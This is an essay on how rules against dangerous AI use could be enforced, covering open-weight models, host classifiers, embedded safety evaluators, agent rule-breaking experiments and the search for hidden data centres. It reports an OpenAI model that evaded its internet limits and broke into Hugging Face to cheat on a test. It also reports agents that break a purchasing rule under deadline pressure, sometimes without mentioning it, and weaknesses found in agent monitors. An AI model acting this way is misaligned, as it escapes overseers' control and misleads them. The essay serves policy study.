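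A published model can also become more capable after its release. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the second stage of training uses reinforcement learning to teach a model skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, according to Kaplan's figures in IT之家. This suggests that a group with good open weights could skip the first stage and still end up with a better model than the one it downloaded.

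### What slows the spread

A shortage of chips can delay new open models, but it does little to stop people from copying and running those already published. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, and the US government has tightened its rules on such rentals. According to Tom's Hardware, Zhipu (also known as Z.AI), which makes the GLM models, has postponed releases as a result. DeepSeek is trying to switch to chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

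Closed developers are also making their models harder to copy. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one, which can save much of the research that went into the original. Many people in the industry believe that Chinese companies caught up partly in this way, though several of those companies deny it. In October 2026, Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, and developers increasingly hide their models' written reasoning. These measures are reportedly affecting DeepSeek. Tom's Hardware bases its nine-month estimate on such defences and the shortage of chips. If distillation contributed less than people think, the lag should grow less than Tom's Hardware estimates.

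Some companies have stopped publishing their best weights. Alibaba offers its large Qwen 4 model only through its own service. Meta, which published the Llama models, did the same with Muse Spark in April 2026. Other companies have started publishing weights. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, and the US company Thinking Machines recently published a small model that scores as well as Alibaba's open model of similar size.

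The lag depends on the best model that anyone publishes, so most companies could stop publishing weights without changing it much. By Raschka's figures, if only US companies had published weights, the lag on 3 December would have been 177 days instead of 93, giving defenders nearly three more months. To gain much more time, governments would have to persuade or compel every capable developer in every country to withhold its weights, which is again the problem of getting many actors to follow a rule.

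### From spread to unenforceability

These facts support an argument that rules against dangerous uses of AI will become unenforceable:

1. Whatever closed frontier models can do, open-weight models will be able to do some months later.
2. Nobody can recall an open-weight model or guarantee that its safeguards stay in place.
3. Each capability needs less and less hardware, so the number of people who have access to it keeps growing.
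4. Nobody can monitor what so many people do on their own computers, except through surveillance that a free society would not accept.
5. For some capabilities, a single misuse could be a catastrophe.
6. Therefore no acceptable system of monitoring can enforce a rule against misusing those capabilities.

The evidence is strongest for the claim that publication is irreversible. Open models have always caught up in the last few years, but that pattern will continue only if companies keep publishing. No common standard stops them from doing so, and Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model of a kind that another considers too dangerous to release. Hardware needs are falling, but for now far fewer people can run the largest open models than can download them, which limits the number of potential offenders.

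The argument is weaker when it infers that rules can't be enforced if people run models on private computers, because this assumes that monitors must observe the use of the model itself. A person who wants to cause harm usually also has to buy materials, move money or break into a guarded network, and each of these can leave evidence outside the computer. That evidence may be enough to enforce rules against crimes such as fraud. The argument is most serious for catastrophic misuse, where the evidence may come too late to prevent the harm.

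It also applies to only some kinds of rule. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner separates rules about the frontier from rules about a fixed level of capability. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, so few actors can afford it at any one time, and a rule about the frontier can focus on them. The cost of reaching a fixed level, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, falls quickly once somebody has reached it.

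In case A, where a known developer exceeds a training limit, the spread of older models hardly affects enforcement. In case B, an undeclared group seeking a fixed level of capability becomes harder to find every year because it needs fewer chips, though a group trying to overtake the frontier still needs a large cluster. The argument that the spread of capable models undermines enforcement is strongest in case C, where an individual has downloaded a model.

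Toner uses the same reasoning against strict central control. She imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more invasive and less effective. A world authority with unlimited powers of inspection would face this problem as much as a network of independent monitors would.

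### Using the delay to prepare

Toner proposes treating the delay before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can strengthen its defences. The buffer starts when experts can clearly predict the capability, which may be well before any model has it. If tests give a year's warning before the first closed model comes out, and an open model follows four months later, defenders have 16 months. If nobody notices the danger until the closed model comes out, they have four. Better forecasting therefore lengthens the buffer, just as delaying release does. Toner also supports limited efforts to delay release.

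Defenders could use the time to help operators of power grids and other critical systems improve their security, or to build the newest models into defensive software before attackers have anything comparable. Toner suggests guarding against engineered diseases by stockpiling protective equipment, developing broad vaccines and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Screening DNA orders can work whether an offender got advice from a closed model, an altered open one or a textbook. Under a screening rule, companies that make DNA to order compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is, so nobody has to search private computers. But screening can only catch orders placed with companies that take part, so its value depends on how many do. Toner's example comes from President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January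 2025, as Özcan and colleagues note. A longer delay is of little use if governments abandon the defences they were meant to build in that time.

The main objection is that the delay is too short. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open release, Papadatos, who points out that an extortion gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, answers that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. His company used an open model to help defend itself during a breach. Both can be right, because a software company can write one fix for everybody, but each hospital still has to install it without interrupting its work. Toner concedes that the delay may prove too short or the defences too difficult, and that she would not like society's chances if several such threats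 arrived within a few years.

The buffer can also disappear without a new release. Toner notes that someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Defenders would then get no warning from watching the frontier. They usually do get one, because closed models show what open ones will probably be able to do later, as NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, pointed out in 2024. Careful tests of closed models can therefore partly make up for the missing tests of open ones. However, AISI cautions that its measured lag does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

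Toner limits her proposal to misuse by people. Societies have long experience of adapting to the misuse of powerful tools, but none of adapting to machines more capable than humans, and she is much less confident that adaptation would help if such a machine escaped human control. She is more favourable to chip controls meant to limit how many actors can build the largest clusters, or to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

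## Monitoring by AI companies and outside assessors

The most capable AI is available only through the company that hosts it until an open-weight model catches up a few months later. During those months, the company can enforce its own rules on users without a central authority. Outside assessors have recently begun to examine the companies too.

### How a company polices its own service

A host's monitoring has several steps, and the company itself controls most of them.

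| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | One request or answer | A risk score | Software, at a limit the company sets |
| Account review | Weeks of activity, often across several accounts | A list of suspicious accounts | The company's investigators |
| Identity check | Identity documents, payment and business details | Full access, limited access or none | The company |
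| Ban | The investigators' findings | A closed account | The company |
| Warning | Whatever findings the company shares | A notice to victims, police or other AI companies | Each recipient |

Classifiers are models that sort text into categories. One checks the user's request, and another checks the answer as the main model writes it, so that software can cut off a dangerous answer before it is complete. Reviewing activity across an account is also necessary, because a harmful project may consist of many requests that each look innocent. For example, a nurse and a poisoner might ask the same question about a toxin, and a reviewer would need to see the rest of their activity to tell them apart.

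Anthropic's researchers have tested how well classifiers block prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86 per cent of 10,000 artificial prompts succeeded without classifiers, and 4.4 per cent succeeded with them. The classifiers also refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary users' requests and added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system in which a simple classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more computation. The system used about a fortieth of the computation needed to run the second classifier on all traffic, and it refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. At that rate, a service with 100 million requests a day would still refuse 50,000 of them, some from people with good reasons for asking.

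These results come mainly from topics such as chemical and biological weapons, where a company can define fairly precisely what it forbids. Hacking is harder to filter because criminals and security staff ask for much the same help. A fixed set of prompts also doesn't capture how people adapt their attempts. In a test that Anthropic held in February 2025, a few members of the public got past every level.

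Account review has no comparable detection rate, since companies report the violators they caught and don't know how many they missed. Anthropic's misuse reports do show what happens after detection. In September 2025 the company noticed a group, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, using Claude to break into about 30 organisations. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts, warned victims and informed the authorities. According to *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses*, a TechRadar opinion article by a manager at the software company GitLab, Anthropic found that AI agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in fewer than seven times. In another case, criminals with little technical skill used Claude to write ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, and sold it for $400 to $1,200.

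In both cases the safeguards let harmful work through and investigators noticed it later. Late detection can still limit the damage from an extortion scheme by identifying the people behind it. It would help against a biological attack only if the preparations lasted longer than the investigation.

### Customers who go elsewhere

A host can monitor only its own service, and someone it bans can try a competitor. Hosts could make bans more severe by sharing them, much as members of a trading group share blacklists of cheats. The leading US developers agreed in 2025 to exchange information about threats through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. If they also enforced each other's bans, a customer whom one company banned by mistake would lose access to all of them. A customer who had broken the rules could still use a host outside the group or download an open-weight model.

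Attackers are already using open models, according to the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The agency said that since September attackers had increasingly used automated tools originally made for testing security (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). They ran these tools with cheap open models or with commercial models, buying access from illegal resellers. One such tool was reportedly behind an incident at the European Commission in October.

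When a criminal runs an open model himself, no host sees his requests. When he buys access from a reseller, the host sees the requests, but its identity check identifies the reseller or the owner of a stolen account. The host can close the account and still not know who made the requests. The NCSC did not say how many attackers used open models and how many used resold access, so readers can't tell from its description how many attacks stricter hosts would have prevented.

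Potential targets can also monitor their own networks. A hospital that does so can notice an intruder whichever AI model the intruder uses. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but they exploited familiar weaknesses, and good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. They were also noisy, which makes them easy for the target to detect, although the agency warns that future tools may be quieter. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists the agency's advice, which includes planting decoys, such as false login details, where no legitimate user would go. Legitimate users have almost no reason to touch a decoy, so its alarms are much less likely to be false than a classifier's.

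Defenders may have less time to prepare than the average open-weight lag suggests. In spring 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, warned organisations not to assume that attackers would be many months behind the frontier. One of the agency's reasons, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*, was that researchers had used cheap open-weight models to reproduce many of the software weaknesses that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had found. Reproducing a discovery is easier than making it, so this doesn't show that the open models were equally capable. But attackers may not need an equally capable model to use a frontier model's findings once they are public.

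### When safeguards block defenders

Hosts could respond to misuse by making their filters stricter, but an incident in July 2026 showed that filters can also block legitimate security work. An OpenAI model undergoing a security test got around the limits on its internet access and broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Hugging Face turned to commercial frontier models for help with its investigation, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it ran the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead.

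Brian Williamson, a consultant, recounts the incident in an opinion article for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations. He argues that governments should welcome open models, including Chinese ones, because determined attackers will get capable models anyway and restrictions mostly handicap defenders. He quotes the cybersecurity expert Anne Neuberger as saying that the first steps of attacking a network and of defending it look exactly the same. If so, a classifier that reads only the request cannot distinguish the two, however much it improves.

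An identity check can supply some of the missing information. A host could relax its filters for hospitals, banks and security companies that have verified their identity, and keep them strict for everyone else. The customer would have to arrange this before an emergency, and the host would decide who counts as a defender. Hugging Face avoided having to ask for permission by using an open model. Attackers can do the same, as the NCSC's account shows. Williamson has a good case for giving defenders access to capable models, but one incident is not enough to show that publishing them helps defenders more than attackers.

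### Who watches the host

In the Hugging Face incident, the danger came from OpenAI's own model during a test OpenAI was running, so monitoring customers would not have caught it. A company that investigates itself may also not want to publish what it finds. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control.

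Outsiders had little time to investigate the incident. Two staff members of METR (a non-profit that evaluates frontier models) and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

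Companies also publish their own assessments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomes a 186-page report in which Anthropic disclosed some alarming things it did not have to reveal. His favourable view depends on the assumption that the company did not leave out the worst. An outsider can check that assumption only by seeing what the public version omits. METR (2026) had this access in March for a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy, and METR publicly reviewed both the company's reasoning and its redactions.

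In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company computers and access to internal systems, which lets them see much more than a finished report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the public cannot see all the evidence about its safety work because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Independent evaluators can examine that evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company calls the comparison imperfect. METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, whereas a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

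OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations that will work inside the company. Apollo Research will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers, and Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests. Their terms are narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

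| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What they see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Selected models, training data and records of suspicious behaviour | A handful of models and their written reasoning, plus selected tests and records |
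| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Material that it considers too secret, risky or impractical to share | Anything it has not approved |
| What they may publish | Their findings, with narrow redactions | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information | A report on released models only, with redactions |

The other two assessors at OpenAI have different tasks. METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run and decide for itself what to look for. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help debug training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He is glad that OpenAI voluntarily invited credible assessors, but says the programme does not fulfil Altman's promise. Transluce agrees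 about its own part, stating in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

One of the main differences between Anthropic and OpenAI is how freely assessors can talk to staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague. At OpenAI, if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, the assessors must involve the company before discussing anything of substance. An employee who wants to report a violation by his managers is unlikely to accept that condition. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, adds in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal chat, where they could see what employees tell one another. OpenAI replied that assessors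 can ask to speak to people not on the list, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

### What the assessors may publish

All these arrangements let the company ask for redactions. Anthropic can require them only in categories that it and METR agreed on beforehand, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. OpenAI cannot demand that Apollo Research remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo Research can publish evidence from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors establish it another way.

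Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement. Transluce will likewise report which requests for access OpenAI declined. These disclosures discourage the company from withholding evidence, since readers learn that something was withheld and can become suspicious. Readers still won't know whether the company is hiding a violation or protecting an ordinary trade secret.

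In case A, a known developer exceeds a training limit, probably with a model it has not yet released. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company but belongs to the same organisation. METR's team at Anthropic is better placed to notice an oversized training run, but Anthropic treats information about compute and training as a commercial secret, so METR might have to leave out the size of the run. An agreement on training limits could allow the assessor to publish whether a run exceeded the limit without giving the exact figure.

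Companies have reasons to worry about leaks. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents of its own. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is sensible when a report describes a security hole that criminals could use. But if assessors find that a developer broke an agreement, a delay mainly gives the developer time to finish what it was doing.

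The companies also choose their assessors. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, says that experts are concerned about this and that both companies had earlier sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic has created three levels of access, and only evaluators at the upper two can publish without its approval. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, is at the lowest level. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Even an unpaid assessor has some reason to be lenient if it needs the company's goodwill for its next assessment.

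METR's work on Anthropic shows little sign of this so far. In November, METR published a review of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and NPR reports that the findings led to calls for new regulation. Outside assessment can therefore make a violation more likely to become known. But assessors can't fine a developer or stop a training run, and no law requires either company to let them stay.

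### Automating the inspector

A team of six people can read only a small fraction of what a frontier developer produces. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that manual checks can't keep pace with AI systems, however much a company is willing to spend. A system may contain dozens of models from different suppliers, and its developers change it constantly, so an assessment may be out of date before the assessors finish it. They also cite an estimate that complying with the European Union's AI Act could cost up to 17 per cent of the total expense of an AI system.

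Marino and Lane propose two programs, the Inspector and the Mechanic. The Inspector uses information about an AI system to assess whether it complies with a law. If it does not, the Inspector identifies the fault, such as a dataset with too many errors, and the provision it violates. The Mechanic then alters the data, code or model and reruns the Inspector, repeating the process until the system passes. The worst mistake would be to pass a system that breaks the law, because the Mechanic would then leave it unchanged.

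Marino and Lane propose a design but have not shown that it works. They acknowledge that the Inspector needs complete, current and truthful information, and that verifying facts about a system without direct access to it is still an unsolved problem. If the company runs the Inspector, it is again checking itself. If a regulator runs it, the company may withhold so much information that the Inspector cannot identify what needs repair. The Mechanic might also find a change that passes the Inspector's checks without removing the fault. Automation could still save a lot of work on rules about records and data, where both sides can agree on what to measure.

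### Why one test of a model is not enough

AI agents will do more and more of the activity that regulators want to check, and an agent may break a rule that its owner has told it about. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models as purchasing assistants choosing a printer toner supplier for a simulated company. An environmental rule called for a certified supplier on purchases above $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. The researchers varied the wording of the rule (an order, a neutral statement of fact or explicit permission to ignore it) and the threatened penalty (none or one of three fines). The models answered each version 25 times.

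Across all twelve combinations, the least compliant model chose a certified supplier 43.5 per cent of the time and the most compliant 89.5 per cent. Neither standard tests nor developers' descriptions of how they trained the models predicted which ones would do well. The permissive wording makes it hard to treat the averages as rates of law-breaking, but large differences also appeared when the rule was an order.

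Some models behaved like the offenders in Becker's theory, who compare the gain with the expected penalty. Gemini 3 Flash complied every time when it was given the rule as an order. When it was also told that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, the same amount that breaking the rule would save, it complied only 34 per cent of the time. Compliance returned to 100 per cent when an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. A weak threat therefore produced less compliance than no threat, apparently because it made the fine a price for breaking the rule. News that another company had been fined increased compliance. With a neutrally worded rule and a small fine, it raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8 to 92 per cent.

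The agents broke the rule most often under deadlines. With the same neutral wording and small fine, no model complied more than 9 per cent of the time when an employee said the purchase was urgent. An instruction to follow all laws, whatever the user asked, restored full compliance only in Qwen 3.5 Flash. A company that tested its agent without time pressure could therefore get a badly misleading result.

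Okamoto and colleagues conclude that companies have to check each transaction. If an agent makes 10,000 purchases and complies with the rule in 89.5 per cent of them, about 1,050 purchases break the rule, and the average does not show which ones. Real agents may do better, because the experiment deliberately put the models under pressure and did not include the strongest models of late 2026. But even 99 per cent compliance would leave 100 violations to find.

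A monitor could find many of these violations by reading the agents' explanations, because the agent mentioned the rule it was breaking in 96 per cent of 6,743 violations. In the other 4 per cent, the agent did not mention the rule. Two of the most compliant models, Mistral Small and Qwen 3.5 Flash, had the highest shares of these silent violations. For this rule, a simpler check would catch those too. Software can compare the chosen supplier with a list of certified companies without reading the agent's explanation.

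Many rules have no such outside record, so the monitor has to judge the agent's behaviour or its written reasoning. In December 2026 AISI reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor in this way. METR's published reviews describe two three-week exercises that year in which outsiders found new weaknesses in the systems OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own agents. Until such monitors improve, a rule is easier to enforce if breaking it leaves a trace that the agent does not write itself, such as a payment, a delivery or a chip's record of use.

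## Finding undeclared data centres

A large data centre leaves traces that its operator can't easily hide. It gives off heat, draws electricity day and night, and contains equipment that somebody had to sell, ship and install. These traces matter most in case B, where an unknown group trains a model at undeclared sites.

### What each method observes

Epoch AI searches for data centres from the outside, mostly with public sources. Its *Methodology* names three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory in a satellite image: cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. The search often starts with written sources. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognised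 the site because its buildings matched those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

Cooling equipment also indicates how much power the chips use, since more and larger fans remove more heat. At a Google site in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit document. But when they mistook the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

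The same approach works on sites in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW, partly from satellite images. Epoch AI judged that one building was operating, partly because it could see signs of moving fans. However, the site was already publicly known, and measuring a known site is easier than finding a secret one.

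Other methods need more cooperation.

| Method | What it observes | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Construction, cooling equipment and heat | Nobody's |
| Aircraft and drones | The same features in finer detail | The host state's, for access to its airspace |
| Electricity records | A high load that hardly changes between day and night | The power company's |
| Ground sensors | Vibration, noise and electromagnetic emissions | That of whoever controls the land nearby |
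| Trade and financial records | Chips, specialised equipment and money changing hands | That of a government or company with reliable records |
| Whistleblowers | What workers and suppliers know | The insider's |
| Intelligence services | Communications and informants' reports | Nobody's |
| Inspections | The inside of the building | The host state's |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that infrared satellite images could show whether a data centre is in use, because constant cooling may keep the building within a narrow temperature range all day. Satellites are unlikely to reveal whether the chips inside run AI or something else. Ground sensors can help confirm a suspected underground site, but nobody can search a whole country with them. Electricity records cover a much larger area, and the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent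 the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats them as easier for governments to share than most intelligence because they are less sensitive.

Comparing two countries' trade records can reveal a discrepancy that neither government has reported. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Tracing individual shipments is much harder. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, combined trade data with Chinese government records and company ownership records. It identified 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips worth about $13.4 million, less than half a per cent of the gap between the two countries' figures. C4ADS says its findings almost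 certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned.

AI speeds up the search where there is a lot of material. Image classifiers can screen more satellite pictures than people could examine. Epoch AI uses AI tools to find local governments' permit databases and search them for addresses, generator capacities and building plans, though a person sometimes has to check the details. These tools are less useful where local governments don't publish permits.

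### Why hidden sites are the hardest problem

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of any agreement based on AI hardware into three sub-problems:

- **Preventing escape from the control regime:** making sure that chips in monitored sites do not break the rules.
- **Preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition:** making sure that new chips go only to monitored sites.
- **Detecting hidden capacity:** finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

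Each sub-problem may have a breaking point, the compute threshold at which enforcement stops working. As algorithms improve, an agreement has to cover smaller groups of chips to remain effective.

As a last resort, governments can cut the power to a monitored site if inspectors remain unsure what it is being used for. They can also halt the production of new chips, because only a handful of factories and suppliers can make frontier AI chips. Both options still work when the threshold falls, although enforcement costs more as the number of capable actors grows. But governments cannot cut the power to a site they have not found, and smaller sites are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore conclude that detecting hidden capacity is likely to fail first.

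A comparison of eight proposals for international agreements found that they concentrate on preventing escape from monitored sites. That focus may be partly sensible, since research on monitored sites could produce results sooner. But even an agreement that works perfectly at declared sites covers only the compute its members choose to declare. The comparison also considers only technical feasibility, and a government may refuse inspections that fall far short of what the technology allows.

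### What remains visible as a site shrinks

One H100 chip uses 700 watts, about as much as an average American home. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 MW, including the other equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the visible signs of a site change as it gets smaller.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills, by their electricity use |
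| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-size businesses in the United States alone |

The largest of these sites would need only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. In the United States, 3 per cent of commercial buildings with up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A tall row of cooling towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough to attract attention. But a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has chillers like those on many ordinary buildings. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container, with nothing on the outside to distinguish it.

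Large data centres are not always easy to recognise. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of chips without any obvious cooling fans outside, although it expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that an operator could hide even a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think it would be difficult.

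A cluster of 2,900 H100s can complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in 100 days and would draw only about 3 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable above 10 MW. If efficiency improves sixfold each year for two more years, a site with the same capability would draw less than 0.1 MW. Satellites will remain useful for finding the much larger sites of a group that wants to overtake the frontier.

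### How strong is the evidence for 10 megawatts?

The 10 MW figure comes from a single image classifier, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Those four had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW, and one was a small university cluster.

Four sites are too few to establish how well the classifier works on small data centres. A classifier that recognised 30 per cent of them would still miss all four about 24 per cent of the time (0.7⁴). None of the missed sites was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so satellite detection may start to fail near 10 MW or only at much smaller sizes. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the experiment does not establish the smallest detectable size and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

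A classifier that finds every large data centre in a sample may also mistake other buildings for data centres. An inspectorate has to know how often this happens, because it determines how many places inspectors would have to visit.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

Investigators can also add up the chips that manufacturers have sold and try to account for each one. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that owned them, but the facilities it had identified held only about three million, or 15 per cent of the total. At least 12.7 million of the chips with known owners were therefore in facilities it had not identified.

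That gap existed mostly because the search was incomplete. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 large sites in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that by September 2026 the database included 86 sites with about 44 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. By 3 December its estimated coverage was 46 per cent. These newer percentages measure computing capacity, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier 15 per cent, which measured the number of chips. They are also uncertain, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent for the December figure.

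Even so, Epoch AI located a large share of the world's AI compute without the power to demand information. Company announcements, news reports and permits helped, but a secret project would try to avoid producing them. Epoch AI also prioritises large sites, and says that the many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute. Some of these are ten times the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellite detection to start failing. They remain unfound partly because nobody has searched thoroughly enough.

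Of the 4.5 million chips without an identified owner, 1.12 million went to buyers in China and 3.36 million to other buyers. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership, the second group includes smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, scientific laboratories and businesses that run their own models. One of the cloud companies, CoreWeave, has 850 MW of active data centres. Most of these owners are missing from the records because they are too small or too numerous to list separately, so their absence is not a sign that they are hiding anything.

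Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Secretly bringing all those chips together would take an extraordinary effort, but a violator might need far fewer. If the chips were as fast as H100s, one per cent of them could perform 10²⁵ operations in about a month. Chip accounting can therefore put an upper limit on estimates of a secret project's size without ruling one out.

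A chip with a known owner may also not be where the records suggest. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. The difference of about 50,000 does not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's calculations include the possibility that none of those processors reached China.

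Using many such cases and reports about Chinese resellers, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, largely because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI considered anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. Analysts can therefore estimate roughly how many chips have been smuggled, but a government also needs to know where the chips are before it can inspect them.

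### Too many buildings to inspect

False alarms become a much bigger problem when the search extends to small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. If ten data centres in each group were undeclared AI sites, a monitor that detected 90 per cent of these and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others would find nine undeclared sites in each group. It would also raise about 3 to 13 false alarms among data centres above 10 MW, and about 100 to 300 among those above 0.1 MW.

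| Search covers sites above | Data centres | Correct alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | 9 | 3 to 13 |
| 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | 9 | 100 to 300 |

Inspectors could visit every suspected site in the search for data centres above 10 MW. In the wider search, only 3 to 8 per cent of the alarms would be correct. The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. At that pace, visiting every suspected site in the wider search would take 6 to 17 years.

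These figures are optimistic because they include only buildings that researchers already classify as data centres. A hidden site might look like any other business with a similar electricity load. If the search covered a million such buildings, a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would produce about 10,000 false alarms. The draft treaty raises the possibility of sending inspectors to all aluminium smelters, which use about as much power as large data centres. That might be practical for smelters, but not for buildings as numerous as supermarkets.

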